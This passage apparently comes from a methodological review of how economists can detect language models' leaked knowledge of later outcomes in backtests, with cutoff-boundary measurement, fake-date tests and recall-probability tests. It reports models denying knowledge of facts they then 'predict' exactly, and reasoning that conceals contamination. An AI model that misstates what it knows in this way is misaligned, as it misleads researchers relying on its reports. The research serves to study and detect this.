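Crane and colleagues, whose main concern is the kind of mistake a model makes about the past, asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly values of four US series going back to the 1940s. They asked for each value ten times and averaged the answers. For the 2010s, the typical error (the root of the average squared error) was 0.07 percentage points for unemployment and 0.15 for inflation, but 1.07 for GDP growth and 2.60 for growth in industrial production. Lopez-Lira and colleagues report much better GDP recall for GPT-4o.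 The models and prompts differ, and part of the gap may come from the definition of growth, since Crane and colleagues asked for one quarter's growth at an annual rate, which varies far more than growth over a full year.

Accuracy also declined before the cutoff. Errors for most of the series roughly doubled in the year before April 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's stated cutoff. Crane and colleagues suggest this happened because books and academic papers about a given quarter take months or years to appear, so the training text contains less about the most recent quarters. The model's knowledge therefore declines gradually, which makes it hard to tell where that knowledge ends.

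The model also mixed first-release GDP figures with later revisions. Statistical agencies revise GDP for years after the first release, and a forecaster at the time has only the early figures. Crane and colleagues asked the model for the first release of each quarter from 1980 to 2019. The weighted average that best matched its answers put 0.66 on the first release and 0.34 on the fully revised figure. If the first release was 2% and the revised figure is 5%, the model would answer about 3% on average. A model playing a forecaster of the period would therefore start with data that already include some later revisions.

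A second kind of blurring would be across quarters, if growth in the next quarter affected the model's answer for this one. Crane and colleagues built a test for this from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They asked for the first release of GDP growth in quarter t and told the model not to use data for any later quarter. Let yₜ be the published figure and ŷₜ the model's answer. The recall error is

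eₜ = yₜ − ŷₜ

Let Fₜ be the survey's median forecast, made in quarter t, of growth in quarter t+1. The surprise in the next quarter is

sₜ₊₁ = yₜ₊₁ − Fₜ

If the model followed the instruction, its recall error eₜ should be unrelated to the next quarter's growth surprise sₜ₊₁, which had not yet happened. Crane and colleagues therefore regressed eₜ on sₜ₊₁. A negative coefficient means that the model tends to give a higher answer for this quarter when next quarter's growth is unexpectedly strong.

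The surprise alone had no significant effect. With controls for growth in the current and two previous quarters and for the survey forecast, its coefficient was −0.27 for 1960–1989 and −0.16 for 1990–2024 without 2020, both clearly different from zero. In the later period, a surprise of two percentage points would raise the model's answer by about a third of a point. Over the whole period, including 2020, the effect disappeared, perhaps because a few extreme pandemic quarters dominate the regression.

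The test assumes that the survey forecast is rational, meaning that it uses everything known at the time. Economists have shown that this isn't quite true. If forecasters overlooked some available information, part of the "surprise" was predictable, and a model's output could be correlated with it without any later knowledge. Crane and colleagues reply that it would be odd for a model to forecast better than the professionals and still make recall errors that the same information could have corrected. That is a reasonable answer, but timing is also a problem. The survey takes place in the middle month of the quarter, so sₜ₊₁ includes news from the quarter's last weeks, which the instruction didn't rule out using. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which is fair because it depends on the controls.

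Their evidence on release dates is easier to interpret. For every day over 60 weeks from January 2014, they asked the model which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of the answers for at least one indicator named a figure that the agency had not yet published. This happened on no more than 7% of days for any single indicator, but the errors fell on different days. Telling the model to name a new release whenever it was at least 51% sure reduced out-of-date answers for consumer prices but increased premature ones. An instruction to use "only what was public on this date" therefore relies on the model's knowledge of the publication calendar, which is only approximate.

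### Comparing what models know with what they claim to know

*LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can report where its own knowledge ends. It used FinDendro, a benchmark of 2,226 dated US facts from January 1999 to September 2026. The benchmark contains 1,353 monthly values of twelve economic and financial series, 540 month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 monthly outcomes for the Federal Reserve's interest-rate target. The economic figures are first releases, and the share prices are those quoted at the time, without adjustment for later splits.

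Each fact yields four multiple-choice prompts. For US inflation in June 2023, the candidate values are 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%, and the prompts are:

- **Value:** what was inflation in June 2023?
- **Recall:** the same question, but each value appears twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.
- **Predict:** predict inflation in June 2023, again with each value either as something already known or as a prediction.
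- **Dated prediction:** the same as the previous prompt, after an instruction to assume that today is May 31, 2023.

Some answers are easy to get right without knowing the fact. For 47% of the numerical facts, choosing the value closest to last month's gives the correct answer, so Qian and colleagues leave these out when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve left its target unchanged in 78% of months, so they compute accuracy separately for increases, decreases and no change, then average the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" then scores one third. After the exclusions, 1,340 facts remain, on which guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.27.

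| Model | Correct | Claims to know | Correct when it claims to know | Correct when it says it does not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The claims are a poor filter for a backtest, although every model was more accurate on the facts it claimed to know. If an economist drops every fact that GPT-5 claims to know, 46% of the facts from the period the model knows remain. GPT-5 still gets 75% of these right, compared with 33% of the facts from after that period. The gap between accuracy and claimed knowledge is widest for share prices, where GPT-5 was right 59% of the time but claimed to know only 5% of the facts.

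These denials need not be outright false. Choosing among four values is easier than producing one, so a vague memory could be enough to pick the right option but too weak to justify a claim to know it. A vague memory is still enough to contaminate a forecast.

With the declared date, the share of GPT-5's answers that claimed prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, but accuracy barely changed, going from 76% to 75%. When told that it was December 31, 2020, GPT-5 said it did not know Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, but "predicted" $55.51, which was exactly right. GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed knowledge more often with the date, but its accuracy also barely changed.

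Qian and colleagues then use the value question to estimate each model's boundary. If B is a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and C is the chance level, the threshold is

T = C + ½(B − C)

The boundary is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above T. The table compares this boundary with the stated cutoff, the model's own answer when asked for its cutoff, and the last drop in the news test.

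| Model | Stated cutoff | Model's own answer | Boundary in Qian and colleagues | Last drop in Pęzik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | None | July 2024 | Third quarter of 2024 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | First quarter of 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | Second quarter of 2021 | September 2023 |

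Qian and colleagues advise economists to choose test periods after the measured boundary, with a margin for uncertainty, and describe stated cutoffs as generally conservative. But starting a test at the boundaries they measured would be unsafe. A backtest of Llama-3.3-70B that began in July 2021 would include more than two years of news that the model can partly recall. A backtest of GPT-4o that began in April 2023 would include months for which the model recalled changes in US payroll employment with an average error of 0.00% in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' test.

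The threshold is part of the reason. If a model scores 80% on the earlier facts and chance is 27%, T is 53.5%. A quarter in which the model scores 50% then falls outside the known period, even though that is nearly twice chance. This rule is useful for comparing models, but anyone running a backtest needs to know when the model's accuracy falls to chance.

### Measuring the boundary for a particular backtest

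The questions should match the outcomes in the backtest as closely as possible. Jia (2026) argues in *HindsightBench* that the boundary depends on the task, and measures it with recall queries about the same market outcomes that the model has to forecast. Across 15 models from seven developers, these boundaries spanned 22 months and fell as much as eight months before the stated cutoffs. For Llama-3.1-70B, which has the same stated cutoff as Llama-3.3-70B, recall lasted until that cutoff, far beyond the 2021 boundary in the table. An economist who forecasts investment by mid-sized companies should ask the model about that investment, and add general news questions, because a model can learn about an outcome indirectly from related events.

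The questions should have answers that nobody could have worked out in advance. Pęzik and colleagues had a model draft about 8,400 questions and kept only 1,713 after checking them by hand, rejecting, for instance, one about the date of Cinco de Mayo. For statistics that agencies revise, it is sensible to score answers against both the first release and the revised figure, since a model that recalls the revised figure still knows the outcome. The questions should cover the period from several years before the stated cutoff to the present, with most of them falling within a year of the cutoff.

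The prompt should require an answer, because a refusal can hide knowledge. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about the period between its two drops. If the backtest gives the model recent prices or headlines, some of the recall questions should include them too. The economist should ask each question several times, because Crane and colleagues found that, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness, only 42% of pairs of responses to the same prompt agreed in their first 50 characters. The economist should also record the exact model version and how the provider runs it, because Jia found that one of the audit's measures changed with the model's numerical precision.

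Before scoring the model, the economist should test three simple rules: repeat the last value, continue the recent trend, or always give the most common answer. The economist should then drop the facts that the first two rules get right and give categories such as "raised" and "unchanged" equal weight. These steps won't catch every good guess. GPT-5 scored 33% on facts after its boundary, when chance was 27%, which could reflect skill at guessing or leftover knowledge. With a model that users can download, the economist can tell guessing from knowledge by testing it on facts from after its release, which it can't have learned. Its accuracy on those facts is a better baseline than theoretical chance.

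The boundary is then the last quarter in which accuracy is clearly above that baseline. How large the gap must be depends on the number of questions. With a baseline of 27%, a model that only guesses will often score up to 38% on 60 questions, but only up to about 33% on 240. FinDendro has roughly 60 usable facts in each recent two-quarter window, so its boundaries could easily be off by a quarter or more.

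The method works only if the model does well on the earlier period. Jia reports no boundary for three small Llama models because they recalled outcomes correctly only 43% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. Qian and colleagues had the same problem with small models whose training cutoffs they knew. Accuracy before and after the cutoff differed by at most about four percentage points. Perplexity on dated news is the better test for such models.

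A test can miss knowledge that a model has, so the economist should use a measured boundary only to move the start of a backtest later. The start should be the latest of three dates: the stated cutoff, the end of any later training that the developer discloses, and the measured boundary. A reasonable minimum margin after that date is one quarter, because the boundaries for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 moved by up to a quarter when Qian and colleagues lowered their threshold from a half to a third of the distance between chance and earlier accuracy. If the measured boundary falls after the stated cutoff, as it did for GPT-3.5, the stated cutoff is unreliable and the margin should be wider. For a downloadable model, the release date is a safe boundary because the downloaded copy can't contain anything learned later. A commercial service may update its model after release, so the economist has to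 repeat the measurement whenever the version changes.

The margin shrinks a sample that is already small. For Anthropic's latest models, a one-quarter margin after the June 2026 cutoff would leave an economist working in early December 2026 with only October and November to test on.

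## Testing for knowledge that nobody could have had

A recall query shows what a model knows, but not whether it uses that knowledge when it processes a document. Correct forecasts don't show this either, because they can come from skill. Sarkar and Vafa therefore choose cases in which skill can't help. An honest forecaster couldn't have written a word that didn't exist on the document's date, and couldn't be right much more than half the time about outcomes decided by chance. Other tests change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the year in the prompt, and check whether the answers change. None of these tests requires an estimate of the best honest forecast.

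### A word that did not exist yet

For their COVID-19 test, Sarkar and Vafa drew 1,000 earnings calls at random from September to November 2019, before the disease had a name. They gave the chat version of Llama 2 the first 2,000 characters of each opening speech, along with the company's name and the date of the call. They instructed the model to consider only information up to the call and to predict the company's risks for 2020. They then used a text search to count how many of the risk lists contained certain terms.

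"COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the lists, whereas the rate without later knowledge would be zero. An analyst in 2019 could have used the terms "pandemic" or "disease outbreak", so these need a comparison group. Sarkar and Vafa therefore repeated the exercise with 1,000 calls from autumn 2018 and asked for risks in 2019. At least one of the two terms appeared in 2.2% of those lists, compared with 8.0% of the lists for 2020. If 2.2% is the normal rate, nearly three quarters of the pandemic warnings for 2020 came from later knowledge.

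Removing the instruction to use only information up to the call raised the share of lists naming COVID-19 to 12.2%, so the instruction had prevented a little under half of the explicit mentions.

The 6.8% counts only the lists that named the disease, and later knowledge may have affected others. Sarkar and Vafa also capped the answers at 128 tokens, about a hundred words, and longer lists might have named the disease more often. They describe their tests as one-sided. A positive result proves that later knowledge leaked, as long as the assumption about what people could have known is right, but a negative result proves very little. A model may use information about 2020 without ever writing "COVID-19", and it may leak a great deal about 2008 even if it leaks nothing about 2020.

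The same idea works for any name that came into use on a known date. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking a model to describe Twitter as of May 2015. An answer that mentions X, the company's later name, contains later knowledge. An economist who studies bank earnings calls from early 2008 could search the model's output for TARP, the rescue program Congress created that October. This search needs text, so it can't check a signal that is only a number.

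### Picking the winners of very close elections

The second test checks whether later knowledge makes predictions more accurate. Researchers often treat very close elections as natural experiments because small accidents decide who wins. Sarkar and Vafa used Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of US politics, to find biographies of both leading candidates in 732 contested US House races from 2014 to 2022. They gave Llama 2 the year, the names and the biographies, told it to use only information from before election day, and asked which candidate was more likely to win. Even in races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, the model named the winner 70% to 80% of the time.

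This result depends on the premise that nobody could have picked the winners of close races from the candidates' biographies. A biography can show who the favorite was, for instance because one candidate already held the seat, but knowing the favorite helps little in races that turn out to be close. Suppose forecasters expect a candidate to win by 5 points, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 points. The candidate will win about 80% of such races overall, but only about 57% of those decided by less than 2 points. Even a candidate with an expected lead of 10 points will win only about 63% of races decided by less than 2 points. Knowing the favorites is therefore unlikely to explain an accuracy of 70% to 80%.

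A more serious problem is that the biographies may contain later facts. Sarkar and Vafa describe no step that dates the biographies or removes such facts. If a biography mentions that its subject entered the House in January 2019, the prompt reveals who won the 2018 race. The answer would then come from the input data rather than the model's memory. Using biographies archived before each election would solve this.

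The sample also allows a check that Sarkar and Vafa don't report. They used the base version of Llama 2, whose pretraining text ends in September 2022, so it can't have memorized who won that November. If it also predicted about 75% of the winners in the close races of 2022, the biographies must reveal the winners. If it was right only half the time, memorization better explains its accuracy in the earlier years.

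One election year may contain too few close races to settle the matter, though, and even the full sample probably has few. If the margins were spread evenly between 0 and 50 points, only about 29 of the 732 races would fall within 2 points, and about 7 within half a point. Coin tosses would pick at least five of seven winners correctly 23% of the time. Until someone repeats the test with dated biographies, the COVID-19 result is the more reliable of the two.

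### Changing the date but not the data

Pandemics and close elections are rare, and most backtests cover neither. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) proposes a test that works for any date and any numerical forecast. The test gives a model two prompts that differ only in their dates. In the paper's example, the model forecasts the lower bound of the Federal Reserve's interest-rate target one year ahead.

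| Part of the prompt | Real date | False date |
|---|---|---|
| Use no knowledge from after | May 15, 2002 | May 15, 2002 |
| Today's date | May 15, 2005 | February 15, 2030 |
| Current interest rate | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Latest economic growth | 3.6% (first quarter of 2005) | 3.6% (fourth quarter of 2029) |
| Latest inflation | 3.5% (April 2005) | 3.5% (January 2030) |
| Forecast the rate on | May 15, 2006 | February 15, 2031 |

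A forecaster whose knowledge really stopped in May 2002 would know nothing about either 2005 or 2030. Its only recent information would be the three figures in the prompt, which are the same in both versions, so its forecasts should be the same. If they differ, the date "2005" has probably led the model to use knowledge from after May 2002.

This reasoning, which Eliseev and Seleznev call test I, depends on two assumptions: that the model obeys the limit, and that a year well beyond the limit doesn't by itself affect the forecast. If both hold, the two prompts must produce the same distribution of forecasts. A difference shows that at least one assumption is false, and Eliseev and Seleznev treat it as evidence that the model doesn't obey the limit.

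Because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, they collected 100 forecasts from each prompt and compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic:

D = maxₓ | F_real(x) − F_false(x) |

F(x) is the share of forecasts at or below x, and D is the largest gap between the two groups' values of F(x). If 80 of the 100 real-date forecasts put the interest rate at 1% or lower, and only 30 of the false-date forecasts do, D is at least 0.5. To find out how often chance would produce such a gap, the researchers pooled the 200 forecasts, split them at random into two groups of 100, and computed D again. They did this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a gap at least as large as the real one.

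They ran the test for 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025. With that many dates, a few low p-values would occur by chance, so they multiplied the smallest one by 80 (the Bonferroni correction). They tested forecasts of the interest rate, inflation and economic growth from Kimi-K2 Instruct, Qwen3 Instruct and DeepSeek-V3.1, three leading downloadable models when the experiments began. Every model failed the test for every variable, with corrected p-values no higher than 0.008, the lowest value that 10,000 splits and 80 dates can normally give.

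One date with a clear difference is enough for a model to fail this test, and a failure doesn't show how much accuracy the model gains. The pattern across dates is more informative, with especially large gaps around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. In November 2008, when the latest figures were 0.8% for growth, 3.7% for inflation and 1% for the interest rate, all three models made lower forecasts under the real date than under the false one. They mostly treated the figures as the start of a recession under the real date, but gave more weight to the risk of inflation under the false date.

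Eliseev and Seleznev also read samples of the models' explanations. For November 2008, Kimi-K2's explanations often cited events after its limit, such as stress in the financial system. DeepSeek-V3.1's did so less often and were based on the historically low interest rate. On its own, that reasoning appears free of later knowledge, but the model drew a different conclusion from the same low rate when the prompt gave the year as 2030.

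### Context bias and the second test

Nearly all the later events in these explanations fell between the limit and the forecast date. A forecaster in November 2008 would have known about them, and an ordinary backtest, in which the limit and the forecast date are the same, would allow the model to use them. Test I therefore shows that the models use information from after the limit, but not that they use the outcome.

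Test II moves the limit up to the real forecast date, so both prompts in the example allow information up to May 15, 2005. This matches an ordinary backtest more closely, but it also means the model's answers can differ for a legitimate reason. Its training data contains a great deal about the economy in early 2005 that isn't in the prompt, and no such background for 2030.

Eliseev and Seleznev call the resulting problem context bias. In a backtest, the model can add its own knowledge of the policy debates and news of the time to the figures in the prompt. It won't have this background for dates after its training ended, so the backtest can overstate how well the model will forecast in real use. Unlike look-ahead contamination, context bias comes from information that was public on the forecast date, so it can remain even if the model obeys the limit perfectly. Adding recent news to the prompt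 in both the backtest and real use would reduce the problem but probably not remove it.

If a model passes test I and fails test II, context bias is the likely cause. All three models failed both, so the statistics can't separate the two problems, but some of the models' explanations can. Given the figures for August 2008, Qwen3 justified a forecast of lower inflation partly by the sharp drop in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Oil had only begun to fall that August, and nobody knew how far it would fall.

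### Other reasons an answer can depend on the date

A model might misread the prompt, treat today's date as the limit, and so fail test I without using anything from after the forecast date. Eliseev and Seleznev also point out that a model might obey the limit under the real date and break it only under the false one, in which case its forecasts for past dates would be sound. It might also react to the year itself, for instance because some years are common in science fiction.

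The false date was always in February, and one model, Qwen3, gave growth forecasts that changed with the month. Large differences remained when Eliseev and Seleznev used the matching month of 2030 instead. Qwen3 also sometimes replied that it had too little data and gave 0.0 or "N/A" as its forecast. Eliseev and Seleznev kept these replies because there were few of them, but it would be better to count them separately, since a change in how often a model refuses would also change the distribution.

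To check the second assumption, they set the limit at August 15, 2025, close to the models' release, so that the models had little or no later knowledge to leak. They then moved today's date forward, as far as 2035. The forecasts shifted somewhat, but mostly far less than they had between the real and false dates. The main exceptions were Qwen3's forecasts from the February 2025 figures, which moved about as much as in the real test. Sensitivity to the date may therefore explain some individual failures, but it is too weak to explain the large gaps around 2008 and 2020. The result could differ with another prompt, so anyone who uses the test should repeat this check.

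Jia uses another method to separate the effect of the date from that of the data. The models in HindsightBench generated market forecasts from monthly snapshots of the US economy, and Jia measured how much more pessimistic they were for crisis months than for calm years. One version of the prompt included the date, another omitted it, and a third shifted it by 66 months, so that calm figures could appear under a crisis date. In the affected models, the pessimism followed the date rather than the figures. The effect of adding the date and the effect of shifting it both appeared in all six of the 2026 models that Jia tested, and in none of the three 2024 models for which the first effect could be measured.

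In a backtest, a prompt that states the date to limit a newer model's knowledge may therefore also bring out the model's knowledge of that period. As in test II, some of that knowledge is legitimate, since people in October 2008 knew they were in a crisis.

### Pretended and real ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models pretending not to know an answer with models that really didn't know it. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. For 201 of the questions, the answer came before the earliest training cutoff among the models, so every model could have learned it. The other 276 answers came after the latest cutoff, so no model could have learned them. The prompt told each model to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023, which was earlier than all the answers.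 A model that followed this instruction should do about equally well on both groups.

Each forecast was scored with the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the probability the model gives to "yes" and y is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. The models did much better on the questions whose answers they could have learned than on the others. The instruction closed 48% of that gap.

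The 52% is a share of the gap, not a difference in accuracy. The remaining difference in Brier scores was 0.064 for ordinary models and 0.086 for reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars receive more coverage.

The gap would mean little if the later questions were harder. Human forecasters on Metaculus did about equally well on the two groups, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. But Li and colleagues used human forecasts made in the first two weeks after each question opened, whereas a model whose knowledge really ended in January 2023 would have to look up to about 16 months ahead for the first group and more than two years for the second. That longer horizon could make the second group harder for the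 model alone.

Comparing the models on identical questions avoids this problem. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204. DeepSeek-V3.2, to which Li and colleagues assign a cutoff around the end of that year, scored 0.136. On questions whose answers neither model could know, GPT-5.1 was slightly better. Qian and colleagues report that DeepSeek has no publicly stated cutoff, but its scores in Li and colleagues' data become sharply worse only around January 2025, which supports Li and colleagues' interpretation.

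Checking the models' written reasoning would not have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o search the reasoning for references to later events, and human reviewers agreed with its judgments in 94% of a sample of 36. GPT-4o found no such references in more than 98% of the texts, but the gap remained. It was largest for the reasoning models, even though their texts were the least likely to contain these references. An economist therefore can't rule out contamination in a backtest by reading the model's explanations, although an explanation that cites a later event is good evidence of contamination.

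### Telling a model to ignore later events

On older models, the instruction works best when a question asks directly about the fact the model should ignore. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1. The instruction changed the answer in about 82.5% of direct factual questions, but in only 19.2% of questions where the later event was a cause of the outcome. For example, a model that knows nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, as planned, but one that uses its knowledge of the pandemic will answer 2021. Forecasting from a historical document is closer to the second kind of question, because the prompt rarely mentions the later event that affected the outcome.

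Better wording helped in tests by Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. Having models restate the limit and recall a relevant dated fact before answering raised GPT-4o's share of correct answers on the causal questions from 51% to 66% and Llama-3.3-70B's from 39% to 59%. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step lowered its share to 25%.

These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. By the looser measure, which counts any changed answer, the same basic instruction worked on GPT-4o for 14% of the causal questions in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* and 57% in Asai and colleagues' study. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model answered correctly without a limit, which may explain part of the difference.

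The evidence on reasoning models is also mixed. In the 2025 study, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on about 70% of the causal questions and OpenAI's o3 on about 50%, far more than the ordinary models. But in Li and colleagues' study, reasoning models had larger gaps than ordinary models. This may be because a model can work out what someone in 2018 would have said about the Olympics, while most forecasting questions have no such obvious answer.

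An instruction can also suppress a remembered answer without producing a sensible forecast. In *ExAnte*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for share prices a year after a given date. When the prompt only set the date, 87% of its answers were suspiciously close to the real price. An explicit ban on later information reduced this to 7%, but the average gap between the model's answers and the forecasts of human analysts of the period rose from $72 to $491.

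Liu and colleagues also asked for the exact dates of events that nobody could have predicted, such as disasters. Ding and colleagues later used an expanded version of these questions on models from early 2026. The table shows how often each model gave the correct date when its limit was 30 days before the event.

| Developer | Older model, Liu and colleagues | Newer model, Ding and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
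| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 9.5% | GPT-5.4: 7.2% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 5.3% | Claude Opus 4.6: 5.2% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro: 94.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 40.5% |

Only Google's model improved clearly; smaller changes mean little because the prompts differed. When the limit was one day before the event, the newer models gave the correct date 44% to 50% of the time. Those figures may exaggerate the leak, since a model that named the day after the limit would be right. The questions are also slightly unfair, because they ask when an event happened while telling the model that it hasn't happened yet.

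Ding and colleagues found that models leak less when told to "use only information available before" a date than when told to "assume today is" that date, and that the instruction works better before the question than after it. They also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to judge whether answers respect a date limit. After training, its leaks on event dates fell from 77% to under 1%, but the share of leaked facts in longer descriptions fell only from 22% to 14%. They didn't test whether the training removed later knowledge from its forecasts.

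The results on newer models give no reason to trust the instruction more. When Qian and colleagues told GPT-5 that the current date was in the past, it almost stopped claiming prior knowledge, but its accuracy barely changed. Models released since mid-2026 may behave differently, but an economist would have to show this for the specific model and task. Removing company names isn't a safe substitute, because when Sarkar and Vafa tried it, GPT-4 could still identify 70% of the firms.

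The instruction is still worth including, worded as a ban and placed at the start of the prompt, because it usually reduces open leaks and takes almost no effort. But a pre-cutoff test with the instruction is still a pre-cutoff test, and the economist should report it as one. Running the backtest with and without the instruction is a useful extra check. If performance drops sharply with the instruction, the original score may have relied on memory. If performance stays the same, the model may have had nothing to leak, or it may have ignored the instruction.

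## Testing whether remembered outcomes reach the forecast

Llama-3.3-70B recalls that Kodak's shares rose on July 29, 2020, and it labels the previous day's headline, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", as "good". Almost any reader would call that headline good news, so the label could be right even if γ, which represents the model's use of recalled outcomes in the contamination equation, were zero. One headline can't show whether recall affected the label, so the tests below need many documents with known outcomes.

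### Comparing results before and after the cutoff

The simplest check is to compare how well the signal predicts outcomes from before and after the model's cutoff. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, write the comparison as one regression:

Y = d₀ + d₁S + d₂P + d₃(S × P) + e

Y is the outcome, S is the text signal, and P is 1 for observations before the model's cutoff and 0 for those after it. The signal's slope is d₁ after the cutoff and d₁ + d₃ before it. A positive d₃ means that the signal predicts the outcome more strongly when the model could have learned that outcome. P should be based on the date of the outcome, so for a model with a December 2023 cutoff, an earnings call from August 2023 paired with investment in early 2024 counts as post-cutoff.

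Interpreting d₃ as contamination requires an assumption that Wu and colleagues call cross-cutoff stability. Apart from any leak, the signal must predict the outcome equally well in both periods, and the signal and the surprises must each vary as much in one period as in the other. Wu and colleagues found no positive d₃ in their comparison on credit downgrades.

A strategy's performance can fall over time for reasons other than lost memory. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) tested a trading strategy based on ChatGPT's labels for headlines from October 2021 to May 2024, all after the model's stated cutoff. The strategy's Sharpe ratio, its average return relative to its variability, fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in early 2024. They suggest that prices absorbed news faster as more investors used language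 models. Knowledge of events after the stated cutoff, as in one version of GPT-3.5, might explain part of the first drop but is unlikely to explain the last. An economist who mistakenly placed the cutoff at the end of 2022 would have attributed the decline to lost memory.

Context bias can also produce a positive d₃, because a model has little background knowledge of the period after its cutoff. Chen and colleagues call a model "stale" when it forecasts more than a year past its cutoff.

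The check can also miss contamination. For the Bloomberg headlines that Gao and colleagues gave to Llama-3.3-70B, a label one step higher, such as "good" instead of "neutral", was associated with a next-day return 0.209 percentage points higher before the cutoff and 0.436 points higher in 2024, after the cutoff. The estimate of d₃ would be about −0.23, more than three standard errors below zero, so the check would not detect contamination. But the model could still have used remembered outcomes to label headlines from before 2024 if headlines were much better predictors in 2024.

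Even with a stable market, a year of new data may be too little. By the estimates discussed below, memory added about 0.07 points to the pre-cutoff slope. The standard error of the difference between the two slopes is also about 0.07, even with 7,568 headlines in the 2024 sample, so the check would usually miss a leak of that size.

Some outcomes that occur after the cutoff are partly known before it. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (2026) evaluated how well language models rank possible drug targets, using later clinical trials as the outcome. The chance that a model ranked a true case above a false one changed by only −0.007 at the cutoff (95% confidence interval −0.035 to 0.021). According to the study, approximate cutoffs could hide a drop, and so could trials that began after the cutoff but had been in the news before it. There was still no drop when the first year after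 each cutoff was left out (the difference was +0.012). Forecasts of corporate investment have the same problem when factories are planned before the cutoff.

The form of the question also affects whether accuracy drops after a model's training cutoff. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models over 26 months with questions that a language model had written from research papers, and found no drop. Fill-in-the-blank questions on the same papers did produce one. Having a language model reword questions that had shown a drop was enough to remove it. An economist who has a model summarize documents before scoring them might therefore see no drop even if the original documents would have produced one.

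Testing several models with different cutoffs is better than testing one. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), which compares models' scores for the same earnings calls, warns that a simple before-and-after difference also includes any drift over calendar time. A second model can help remove that drift. Suppose model A's cutoff is the end of 2023 and model B's is the end of 2024. From 2023 to 2024, A's slope falls from 0.30 to 0.15 and B's from 0.35 to 0.30. B's training data could include the outcomes from both years, so its fall of 0.05 estimates the change in the market. A's extra fall of 0.10 estimates memory's contribution, if the market change affected both models equally.

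Li and colleagues found this kind of pattern in forecasts of world events. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its September 2024 cutoff, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 around January 2025. If harder questions were the only cause, both models should have got worse at the same time.

### The recall query and its three probabilities

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, by Gao and colleagues, proposes the LAP test. If a model uses its memory, its labels should best predict the outcomes it remembers best. An economist can check this using only the pre-cutoff period, without comparing two periods.

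Each observation needs two prompts. In response to the forecast prompt, the model labels the headline "good", "neutral" or "bad", and the economist converts the label to a signal of +1, 0 or −1. In the recall query, the economist asks how the same company's share price moved, and the model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown" from memory. For the Kodak headline of July 28, the recall query must cover July 29, because the label has to predict that day's return.

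The economist then reads the probabilities that the model gives to the three words at the point where its answer begins, and combines them into two numbers:

LAP = P(up) + P(down)

U − D = P(up) − P(down)

LAP (lookahead propensity) measures how likely the model is to name a direction, and U − D measures how strongly it favors "up" over "down". Both are close to 1 for Kodak because almost all the probability was on "up". If the probabilities were 0.55 for "up", 0.40 for "down" and 0.05 for "unknown", LAP would be 0.95 but U − D only 0.15. The model would very likely name a direction but would favor "up" only slightly. A confidently wrong answer also gives a LAP near 1, so LAP doesn't measure whether the memory is correct.

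Each answer word should be a single token, or the model will split its probability over several steps. The economist should check that the three probabilities add up to nearly 1. In Gao and colleagues' data, the sum averaged 1.00 for headlines and 0.96 for earnings calls, with the rest mostly on variants such as "Up". If a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the economist can estimate them less precisely by asking the question many times with random sampling on and counting the answers.

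The first draft, from December 2025, used the name LAP for a different statistic, so its results are not comparable. That statistic was a membership score, which measures whether a text was in the model's training data. It averaged the probabilities of the least likely 20% of tokens in the prompt, because these probabilities tend to be higher when the model was trained on the text. The recall query is the better measure because it concerns the outcome itself, and a model may have learned the headline without learning the next day's return.

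### Checking that the recalled direction means something

A high LAP would be of little interest if the recalled directions were random. Gao and colleagues therefore begin with a validation regression that leaves out the headline:

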